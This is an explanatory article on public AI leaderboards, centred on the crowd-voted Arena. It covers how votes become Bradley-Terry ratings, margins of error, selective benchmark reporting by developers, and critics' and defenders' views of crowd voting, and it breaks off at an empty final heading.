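# Public AI leaderboards as contests for attention, and how they differ from scientific evaluation

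## What a public AI leaderboard is and how votes become a ranking

A public AI leaderboard is a published table that ranks AI models by score and changes as new models enter. Most models on the best-known leaderboards are large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that answer questions and write text or code. Developers quote a model's rank when they launch it, journalists repeat the rank in news stories, and people bet in prediction markets on which company will hold first place.

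Researchers disagree about what the rank is worth. Some regard popular leaderboards mainly as contests for attention. Others think they capture something real that laboratory tests miss, or that they would be informative if they met the standards of scientific measurement. It is hard to take a side without knowing how the numbers are produced, and much of the argument depends on fairly simple arithmetic.

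The scores on a leaderboard often come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For example, every model might be given the same thousand mathematics problems and ranked by the number it answers correctly. A crowd-voted arena is a site that instead ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors ask their own questions and choose between the answers of two unnamed models, without an answer key.

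The best-known crowd-voted arena is Arena. By its own account, it started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and LMSYS, a research group that developed there. It was called Chatbot Arena from 2023 and later LMArena. Its founders turned it into a company in 2025 and promised in the announcement that it would stay neutral. It has been called Arena since 28 January 2026.

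### From shared research tasks to a public vote

Computing researchers have long ranked systems by testing them on the same material, and for most of that time hardly anyone else looked at the results. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, gives every participating team the same documents and search topics, and human assessors judge which of the returned documents are relevant. The audience was largely the participating teams, and TREC's conditions of participation rule out advertising claims based on its results. At WMT, a machine translation workshop that began in 2006, judges spent several years ranking the output of unnamed systems side by side. Many of these judges came from the competing teams. The organisers computed an overall ranking from the comparisons and grouped together the systems they could not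 tell apart. WMT therefore already used most of the methods of a crowd-voted arena, but the people who read its rankings were translation researchers.

The audience grew with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto got about 15% of the pictures wrong, against about 26% for the runner-up, and technology companies and newspapers began to take an interest in what had been a contest for computer-vision specialists. GLUE, a 2018 benchmark of nine English-language tasks, had a website that gave each entry a single average score and accepted new entries all year, so language researchers and corporate laboratories could follow the race between conferences. In little more than a year the best entries passed the human baseline, and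 GLUE's makers released a harder successor.

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 and let anyone with a web browser judge AI models. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), describes a first line-up of popular open-source models meeting in anonymous, random battles. The later research paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), explains why the site's makers wanted an alternative to another benchmark. Fixed questions can leak into training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. Many real requests, such as writing a poem or planning a trip, also have no single right answer to check against. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. English accounted for 77% of the conversations, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so a typical voter compared one pair of answers to one question.

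Arena is much bigger now. On 22 November 2026, its text board, which ranks models for everyday chat, listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The site menu listed 13 leaderboards besides the overall one, covering web development, image and video generation, search, document reading and other areas. Not all of these are based on votes. The Agent board, which opened in June, ranks models on signals from sessions in which they carry out tasks. On 29 June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes across the whole platform. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report of 9 October, gives a newer company figure of tens of millions of visitors a month. Visitors may not be regular users or voters, so the two monthly figures do not show how fast the site grew over the summer.

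### One vote, from prompt to names

A visitor types a prompt, on any subject, into a text box. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses votes from May 2023 to August 2024, when visitors had four choices: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. A visitor who can't decide can keep chatting with the same two models. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (Arena, 2026) explains that the site then draws new models for the next prompt. Some of the models are unreleased, and developers enter them under codenames.

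Votes need to be blind because a visitor who knew that one answer came from a famous company might vote for the company. For this reason, votes from the mode in which visitors pick two named models do not affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site also filters out conversations in which a model reveals its identity. Since September 2025, it has discarded votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

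Some votes now come from people who visited Arena to chat with one model, not to judge two. In March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of single-model chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. The prompts in these sessions are longer, harder and more often about coding, which may well be an improvement. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also reports two biases in the votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates the size of both effects from the votes and corrects the scores for them, much as its "style control" adjustment corrects for length and formatting.

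### From votes to scores

Each vote with a clear preference is a small match with a winner and a loser. To turn millions of them into a table, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that converts wins and losses between pairs into one score per competitor. Every AI model has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

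P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 10 and the 400 come from Elo, the rating system used in chess, and they only set the scale of the ratings. If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's chance is 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. If A is 20 points ahead, the exponent is −0.05 and the chance is about 53%.

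The votes are known and the ratings are not, so a computer searches for the ratings that would have made the actual votes most probable. Suppose that A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C. The formula then predicts that A would win about 76% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. One table can therefore rank hundreds of models, even though most pairs have been compared rarely or not at all.

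The site favours match-ups that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty, which tend to be between models of similar strength. The fitting procedure then reweights the votes so that this uneven sampling does not distort the scores.

At first LMSYS used Elo itself, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of an AI model doesn't change. Elo ratings also depend partly on the order of the games. *Chatbot Arena* describes the switch to Bradley-Terry as an improvement in statistical estimation. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) summarises a comparison of four ranking methods, which found that the same votes can produce different rankings depending on the method and how it is implemented. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is the open-source code behind its boards,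 and anyone can run it on the votes the company has released.

A rating of 1,500 has meaning only in relation to the other ratings on the board. Adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that had not changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because voters were getting harder to please. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. That stability is a good reason to base a ranking on comparisons, but it also means that a high rank shows only that voters preferred a model's answers to the alternatives, not that the answers were good.

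### Why neighbouring ranks are often ties

Like opinion polls, ratings based on votes have a margin of error. It is usually given as a 95% confidence interval, the range of scores that are plausible given the data. The model with a 20-point lead, for example, should win 52.9% of its votes against its rival. After n direct votes, the interval around that share extends about 1.96 × √(0.529 × 0.471 / n) to either side. The interval rules out an even contest only if that margin is smaller than 2.9 percentage points, the distance from 52.9% to 50%, which requires about 1,160 votes.

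Even that is optimistic. With 1,160 votes, luck will push the observed share below 52.9% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50% after all. To detect the lead four times out of five would take roughly 2,400 votes. Smaller gaps are far more expensive, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes:

| Rating gap | Share of votes the higher-rated model wins | Direct votes before a 95% interval around that share excludes 50% |
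|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 45 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 185 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 1,160 |
| 7 points | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
| 1 point | 50.1% | about 460,000 |

The table includes a 7-point row because the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, led by 7 points on 22 November 2026. Lower on the leaderboard that day, neighbouring models were often one point apart or tied.

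Arena's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so its 9.24 million votes would come to about 100 per pair if spread evenly. Its scores are more precise than this average suggests, because the site concentrates votes on close match-ups and because every vote against a shared opponent also helps to place a model. But the intervals are still wide compared with the gaps between models' scores. On a version of the text board from autumn 2026 that lists 421 models, Arena gives most of the leading models a margin of 3 to 6 points either way, while places 4 to 12 all fall within 13 points of each other.

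Arena prints these margins beside the scores, and since 14 November 2025 it has also printed a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could plausibly hold. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. On the autumn board, the first- and second-placed models, both from Google, each had a spread of 1 to 3. The third-placed model, from Meta, had a spread of 1 to 8, and the fourth, from Anthropic, had a spread of 3 to 10.

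Under Arena's rule, two models tie if their rank spreads overlap. This standard is loose enough that the first and fourth models count as tied because both spreads include rank 3, even though the first model's score interval (1,516 to 1,536) lies entirely above the fourth's (1,501 to 1,513). Comparing two models' scores and margins directly is a better way to tell whether one beats the other.

A model's spread narrows as it gets more votes. The models in 23rd and 24th place on that board both scored 1,485, but one had 43,925 votes and a spread from 13th to 34th, while the other, a newer entrant, had 3,995 votes and a spread from 9th to 50th. Spreads are widest on the smaller boards that Arena makes from the same votes by language or subject. On 21 December 2025, the leader of the French-language ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 179 votes, a margin of error of 47 points either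 way, and a spread from 1st to 38th.

A statistically secure lead can still be small in practice. On the autumn board, first place was 39 points ahead of 20th. By the formula, the leader would win about 56% of its votes against the 20th-placed model and about 62% against the 100th. A visitor who tried the first- and 100th-placed models on a few questions could easily prefer the lower-ranked one.

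On 16 October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) still gave the same rank to models it could not separate, and at least two Anthropic models shared first place. A month later, the site began showing ties in the spread instead of the rank column. Each model now has its own rank, so exactly one model is always listed first, however close the second is.

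## The view that popular leaderboards are contests for attention

Some people regard popular leaderboards mainly as contests for attention. In their view, these tables mainly produce a winner that the public can see. For example, the company behind Arena's first-placed model can advertise the top spot even when the model is statistically tied with the next few.

On this view, a developer launching a model can choose from dozens of test results and usually has no duty to publish the poor ones. Most readers will remember that the model came first but not what it was tested on. The publicity attracts users, customers and investors, so the developer has good reason to work on the scores people notice, even if other work would help users more. Leaderboard organisers also have reason to seek attention, because developers gain little from entering a contest that nobody follows. A new leader every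 few weeks makes better news than a tie that lasts all year. Over time, developers and organisers get better at attracting attention, but nothing in this process ensures that they also get better at building or measuring models.

The argument is harder to dismiss than an accusation of fraud because it doesn't depend on anyone cheating. Even if developers ran every test honestly and organisers followed all their own rules, the rewards would still go to visible results over useful ones.

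The view that popular leaderboards are contests for attention combines claims about motive, effect and validity, and some of these can be true when others are false. The organisers of an Olympic sprint final want a television audience, and a medal changes the winner's income, but the fastest runner still wins. To show that developers pick results for publicity, a critic would need to know what they left out and why. To show that rankings change behaviour, the critic would need to compare what people do with and without them. To show that the top model is not the best, the critic would need to check the ranking against an independent measure of quality.

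### What developers choose to show

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission write that benchmarks play a central role in the marketing of new models. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Because they looked for papers mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, their review is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how common these problems are.

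Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted the benchmarks that companies highlighted when they announced new models. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers chose these developers partly by how well their models did on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that the site has some standing even among critics of benchmarking. They read press releases and company blog posts but left out research papers and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's limits and safety tests. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones.

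The researchers recorded every benchmark by hand and merged variants of the same test. Because companies use different words for the same ability, the team also sorted the benchmarks into its own eight broad groups and 22 narrower categories, based on what each benchmark's makers said it measured. This let them compare how a developer labeled a test with how its makers described it. One researcher classified the benchmarks and the others reviewed the results, so the team did not measure how often independent coders would have agreed.

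Developers shared few benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer each, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. To find the most popular ones, the researchers multiplied the number of developers that used a benchmark by the number of releases that featured it and took the square root. A benchmark that one company featured in 16 releases would score 4, while one that eight companies featured once each would score 8. This prevents a company with many releases from making its favourite benchmark look like an industry standard. The top three were AIME 2025 (problems from a US school mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the 15th most highlighted benchmark appeared in 16.0%, so a reader comparing two announcements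 would often find few shared results.

Some of this variety is probably legitimate. The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, and a mathematics contest isn't a useful test of an image generator. Developers also drop old tests once most models do well on them. The inconsistent labels are harder to justify. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, which is defensible, since programming takes reasoning. Alibaba listed it under "text" or "post-training", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence", which the benchmark wasn't designed to measure.

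Something similar happens with the tests that developers use to suggest general intelligence. GPQA Diamond was made to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check. It is now one of five popular benchmarks that Baack and colleagues group under "general knowledge application", and 74.5% of the announcements highlighted at least one of the five. Baack and colleagues object that these tests are presented as covering knowledge or reasoning in general but draw heavily on science and mathematics. The objection fits GPQA Diamond, whose questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, much better than it fits MMLU, an older exam-style test. By their own breakdown, only a third of MMLU is science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

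Criticism of a benchmark did not seem to deter developers from using it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the dataset came after that report, so the criticism did not stop companies from using the test. But Humanity's Last Exam was new in 2025, and mentions of a new benchmark tend to rise through its first year, so the criticism may still have reduced its use.

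Developers also increasingly promote their models with benchmarks they wholly or partly created themselves. There were 36 such cases, more than half of them dating from 2025, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, potential harms or safety. Developers usually report such tests in model cards, so this finding applies only to what they advertise.

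Baack and colleagues conclude that companies now use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress that puts market positioning ahead of scientific comparison. The pattern, especially the shifting labels, fits that conclusion. But the researchers inferred the motive from the announcements, without interviewing the people who wrote them or seeing the scores that the companies did not publish. They also had only one year of data, which cannot show whether marketing has become more influential over time.

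Because business school rankings were public, researchers could see which ones schools left out. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) looked at which rankings 240 MBA programmes displayed on their websites. Schools that did poorly in *U.S. News & World Report* were more likely to display their Princeton Review certification, as they would if they were picking flattering results. Yet the top schools were the least likely to display their rankings, and schools in the middle were the most likely. If AI developers behave similarly, a missing score is not always a bad score, and a critic who wants to prove selective reporting needs the unpublished results.

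### How a published table changes the people in it

Two universities can both produce more research this year than last, but if a newspaper ranks them by research output, one can rise only if the other falls. The sociologists Werron and Ringel use this example in *Rankings* to explain what a ranking adds to a comparison. In their account, a modern ranking has four ingredients: a comparison in which one side's gain is another's loss, numbers, a table or similar picture, and publication.

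The elements of a ranking developed at different times. In 1708 the French critic Roger de Piles gave painters marks from 0 to 20 for composition, drawing, colour and expression, but he didn't calculate overall scores or put the painters in order of merit. Another Frenchman did both in 1810. Numbers make small differences visible, and a table turns those differences into an order. Werron and Ringel consider publication the most important element because it brings in an audience whose favour the competitors can imagine winning from one another. A published ranking makes reputation look scarce, although it isn't naturally so.

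The description fits Arena closely, since its ratings are purely relative and it lists only one model first. In On Think Tanks' *Have you ever thought about rankings as a social phenomenon* (2021), a member of the research group at Bielefeld University argues that rankings create a race rather than speed up one already under way. Regular publication keeps the race going, since a competitor that stops improving will rank lower in the next edition. AI companies would surely compete without Arena, at least for customers and researchers, but the site adds a single public ranking where they can see each other's positions change at any time.

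Organisers have changed too. Ringel, Brankovic and Werron (2020), in *The Organizational Engine of Rankings*, compare older rankings, often the work of one scientist or critic writing for experts, with those of today's ranking organisations, which have specialist staff, publish repeatedly and know how to attract a large lay audience. These organisations also have to sustain the problem they claim to solve, or nobody will need the next edition. Arena's growth from a university project into a company fits this pattern. But when the audience supplies the votes, its size also has a scientific use, so the organiser of a crowd-voted arena would want attention even if it cared only about accuracy.

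Once a ranking is public, the people in it start to change their behaviour because they are being measured. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) calls this "reactivity" and describes it in US law schools, some of which learned to improve their figures without improving the school. The paper identifies two causes. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A school that edges ahead of a rival, perhaps by luck, attracts better students and more money, and after a few years it really is better. The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. Once a school's teaching, reputation and exam results all feed into one number, its managers start to judge every plan by its effect on that number, and can easily neglect whatever the formula omits.

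Both processes could operate among AI developers. A high rank could bring in users and investment, which would help pay for the next model, and that model might then deserve the rank. The contest for attention would then make the ranking more accurate over time, though partly by leaving competitors with fewer users and less investment. Commensuration is the more worrying possibility, because a rating made from votes includes only what voters can see on the screen.

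People can react strongly to a ranking that they don't believe in. The best-documented example is the yearly *U.S. News* ranking of American colleges and graduate schools. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) reports that a change in position can bring champagne and bonuses or emergency meetings and fear for people's jobs. Most educators criticize the methods and resent the rankings' influence, but they cannot ignore the rankings because applicants, former students and employers pay attention to them. An AI researcher who thinks little of Arena may be in a similar position if their company's customers or investors read it.

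*U.S. News* college rankings also provide causal evidence that ranks affect decisions. Good colleges attract applicants with or without a ranking, so a correlation between rank and applications would prove little. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, therefore used natural experiments, in which the published information changed for reasons unrelated to what applicants wanted. When the magazine printed explicit ranks, moving up one place raised the number of applications by one percentage point. When it listed colleges alphabetically, they found no effect on applications, even though readers still had the quality data and an explanation of the method. This strongly supports the claim that audiences remember ranks and not methods, because applicants responded to a college's position but not to the information behind it.

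A college can also lose applicants because of a chance drop in rank. Sauder told the University of Iowa's Obermann Center (2013) that a four-place drop is statistical variation, not a change in quality, and that students and donors don't understand this. If each place has the same effect, a four-place drop would reduce a college's applications by roughly 4%. Ranks near the top of Arena's text leaderboard are similarly noisy.

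It is uncertain how far the college result applies to AI. A student chooses a college once, at great expense, and cannot try it first, whereas someone who wants a chatbot can test three in an afternoon, often for free, and switch next month. Ordinary users may therefore care less about ranks than applicants do, while journalists, investors and managers who buy software for thousands of employees may depend on them more. Werron and Ringel warn against confusing the visibility of rankings with their impact, since much of what ranked organisations do happens out of sight. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing models that just reached first place with models that just missed it. When the gap is a point or two, chance largely decides which model leads, so a jump in sign-ups for the leaders alone would be hard to attribute to quality.

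### Whether the winner is the better model

A contest can pick the right winner even if it attracts publicity and changes behaviour. Critics who doubt that contests do pick the right winner often argue from the history of benchmarks. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) use three episodes, spaced about twenty years apart, to explain how machine learning came to resemble a sport, meaning an activity in which people compete for recognition under standard rules.

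Around 1960 several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, producing 1,800 characters for everyone to use. One method's inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, but it scored 19.6% on the new data. Highleyman mailed copies of the collection to anyone who asked, and it became a standard even though he warned that it was incomplete and had never been meant as one.

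DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded AI generously in the 1960s but lost faith in it in the 1970s. When it resumed funding in 1986, it wanted clearly defined tasks, shared data and scores from a neutral referee, the national standards institute that later set up TREC. This let officials who were not experts see whether a project was making progress. Some researchers disliked the arrangement, which one account compares to being back in first grade. But laboratories were soon testing their systems every hour, and some joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

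The third episode had a public leaderboard and a large prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released 100 million ratings, and more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. In the last hours, contestants kept refreshing the leaderboard. The team that won in 2009 had combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the winning system because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of deploying it. Customers had also begun to stream films, so the company could track what they played, paused and abandoned, and needed star ratings less.

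Orr and Kang argue that competition can create an illusion of progress. Researchers start with a question, such as how to recommend films well, and choose a dataset and a score to stand in for it. Once the competition begins, teams work on raising the score, readers treat a higher score as progress, and drawbacks or benefits that nobody has measured drop out of the discussion. Some teams exploit quirks of the test data, and it is hard to tell them from teams that have solved the problem by looking at the leaderboard alone. Orr and Kang conclude that benchmarking puts competition and ease of use ahead of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.

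Orr and Kang's history supports a narrower conclusion. Netflix kept part of its test data private so that contestants could not tailor their systems to it, and the winners' predictions really were more accurate. The measurement was sound, but it no longer measured what the company needed. In the handwriting case, comparison on shared data exposed a greatly inflated claim, as a scientific test should. Orr and Kang also chose their episodes to illustrate a development, and they acknowledge that other histories are possible. The 2012 ImageNet contest would have been a more favourable example, since the winning neural network pointed towards methods that the whole field later used.

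A crowd-voted arena avoids some of these problems because it has no fixed dataset, but its rankings then depend on the voters. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled training data and evaluation services to AI developers, argues that the voters are poor judges in a polemic against LMArena, as Arena was then called.

Surge compares LMArena to a medical system that chose doctors by asking the average internet user to vote after listening for two seconds, which it says nobody would trust. It argues that visitors skim two answers and click on the one they like without checking facts, so the easiest way for a model to climb the rankings is to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and emojis. In Surge's view, even an entirely invented answer can win if it looks competent. As evidence, Surge cites its own re-grading of 500 votes, more than half of which it disagreed with, and the version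 of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for the site.

Surge blames the leaderboard's design. The voters are unpaid volunteers with no incentive to be careful, and nobody removes those who repeatedly fall for false statements. Surge calls LMArena's statistical corrections an attempt at "alchemy", meaning that they try to produce rigorous evaluation from bad data. It thinks the leaderboard is holding the whole industry back, because developers who chase these votes will build models that sound confident and get things wrong.

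Surge has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells human grading, which many developers would want to buy if they stopped relying on free public votes. Its argument could still be right, but some of its factual claims fall short of a normal standard. The polemic gives no data for the two-second figure. The statement that there is "no quality control" is too strong today, since Arena filters for anomalous voting patterns. That filter does not check whether a voter chose the true answer, however, so Surge's main complaint still applies.

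Surge also treats carelessness and bias as one problem, but they affect a ranking very differently. Suppose that careful voters would prefer model A to model B 64% of the time, a gap of 100 rating points. If half of all voters click at random instead, A's share falls to 57% and the gap shrinks to about 50 points. A still ranks higher, and although the site needs roughly four times as many votes to be sure of that, it has plenty. Random clicking shrinks the gaps between models, but their order changes only if many voters lean the same way for a reason unrelated to quality, such as a liking for bullet points. Surge therefore needs evidence of a shared bias rather than of inattention, and the bias must be strong enough to lift worse models over better ones after Arena has corrected for length and formatting.

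## The view that crowd-voted rankings measure something real

Defenders of crowd voting argue that many things people ask of a chatbot have no correct answer, and that the only way to score the responses is to ask people which they prefer. This argument doesn't depend on voters checking facts. If it is right, preference is part of what a good test should measure, and a test with an answer key will miss it.

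In a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *In the Arena*, Wei-Lin Chiang, one of Arena's creators, gives the example of asking a model to write an email. There is no official correct email to compare the draft against, and people find it hard to give a draft an absolute mark, but they can usually say which of two they like better. His colleague Anastasios Angelopoulos adds that a fixed benchmark can test one ability well, such as knowledge of historical facts, but that researchers could build 50 of these for different abilities and still leave out much of what users care about. He thinks Arena measures "a different kind of performance", not that it is better than every other benchmark.

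Arena differs from an ordinary exam in two ways. Its questions keep changing, which makes answers hard to memorise, and its scores come from preferences, which lets it score answers without an answer key. These features need separate defences, because a critic can accept the first and reject the second. Weekly programming contests, for example, use new questions but have answers that a computer can check.

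### Fresh questions and blind votes

LMArena has said that no model can predict what it will face, because about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh. The best public evidence comes from Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The analysts turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two prompts as duplicates if the similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.7. They chose this threshold by reading examples.

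About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day, and fewer than 1% matched a question in a popular benchmark. Many of the repeats were harmless. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data, and the site removes these duplicates before calculating the ranking. Other visitors sent one question to several pairs of models on the same day. Some asked well-known trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", especially when a new model came out.

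This is good evidence that developers can't climb the ranking by memorising answers. But a developer can learn what voters like without knowing what they will ask, as a student can learn that an examiner likes long essays without seeing the exam paper. The show notes to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a later interview with Angelopoulos, call the site "immune to overfitting", a stronger claim than the evidence on prompts supports.

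Blind voting began partly because the researchers had a conflict of interest. Chiang recalls that the Berkeley group had trained a chatbot and wanted to know how it compared with GPT-4 and other rivals. Votes from strangers who couldn't see the models' names were more convincing than the group's own judgment. Hiding the names now also helps little-known developers compete with famous ones.

Anyone can vote, and defenders regard this as a strength. Surge complains that unpaid volunteers have no reason to be careful. LMArena argues that unpaid people vote because they are interested, and that some are experts whom no labelling firm could hire. We can't tell from either argument how carefully people actually vote. A visitor who asks a model to write an apology to a friend knows better than a hired grader what tone would suit. But people often ask a factual question because they don't know the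 answer, and then having written the prompt doesn't help them judge the responses.

Arena's visitors ask for both kinds of help. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, released with 140,000 conversations in July 2025, reports that about 26% of new prompts on the redesigned site involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, with some overlap. Slightly more than half were in English, a much smaller share than in the site's early months. The case for preference as the right measure is therefore strong for some of these votes and much weaker for others.

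### How the crowd compared with experts

The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* tried to validate the roughly 240,000 votes collected by then. It first checked that the prompts were varied. Software sorted them into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only about 1% of the total.

Some prompts separate a strong model from a weaker one better than others. In a test using 30 prompts about programming games in Python, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 97% of the time. On 30 prompts about films to watch, it won only 53% of the time. An overall ranking therefore depends on what visitors ask. The size of these wins is less certain, because the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a model closely related to GPT-4. Arena (2026) has since reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

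The most important check compared the crowd's votes with expert judgments. The researchers randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd agreed with them between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed much of the disagreement to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

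Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging. Against Llama, the crowd chose it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. If their choices on particular answers had been completely unrelated, both would still have picked GPT-4 Turbo in 0.812 × 0.894, or 72.6%, of battles, and both would have picked Llama in another 2.0%. That makes 74.6% agreement by coincidence, slightly more than the 72.8% the researchers observed. The same calculation for every pair of judges, treating each vote as a win or a loss, gives these figures:

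| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Observed agreement | Agreement if choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

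With so few battles, each observed figure could easily be off by 6 points or more. In battles against Llama, the crowd agreed with the experts about as often as expected by chance. In battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it agreed with them more often than expected by chance, and it agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

But a ranking can be right even when many individual votes are poor, and here the crowd picked the same winner as both experts. By the Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-4 Turbo led Llama by about 250 points in the crowd's votes and by 330 to 370 points in the experts' votes. Careless but unbiased voting would shrink the lead in this way. The experiment doesn't show whether the crowd can correctly order two models of nearly equal quality, as it must at the top of today's leaderboard.

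Surge's graders disagreed with more than half the votes they checked, a far higher share than the Berkeley experts did. Perhaps Surge's graders looked at closer contests or applied a stricter standard. Like Surge's, the Berkeley experts were not neutral, since they came from the university where the site's makers worked.

There is better evidence that the votes track some stable difference between models. Chen and colleagues point out that the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, when it should have drifted towards 50% if voters had become less attentive. They also estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Chatbots plainly improved over that period, and people noticed even though they couldn't see the models' names. But voters who consistently preferred long answers could also produce stable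 results, so stability alone can't show that they reward quality.

### What outsiders can check

Defenders also argue that a public ranking is easier to check than a company's private tests. Arena claims in its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data. This became more plausible in December 2025, when LMArena released its ranking code, Arena-Rank, to replace older public code that nobody had maintained since the project became a company.

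In April 2026, Arena released a dataset of its leaderboard history, covering ten arenas and almost three years. Researchers can use it to trace how models rose and fell in the rankings without collecting old screenshots. For example, it shows that the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500.

Outsiders can now check Arena's arithmetic and study a sample of its data, but they cannot recompute the current ranking from the votes. In August 2024, LMSYS released a log of 1.8 million battles so that others could reproduce its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues based their study on it. In January 2026, LMArena reported 50 million new votes since the previous May and about 145,000 openly released battle records, or roughly 0.3% as many. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, which can contain personal details.

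Arena has also begun to pay for outside research, offering up to $50,000 per project to tenure-track academics at US institutions and promising to "support—not direct" their work (*Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation*, February 2026). It named the first seven projects that spring. Steven Wu and Andrew Ilyas at Carnegie Mellon University lead one on whether developers can game Arena by cheaply training models to please voters. Arena deserves credit for funding a study that could embarrass it, but researchers who depend on its money or data are not fully independent.

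### What people would use instead

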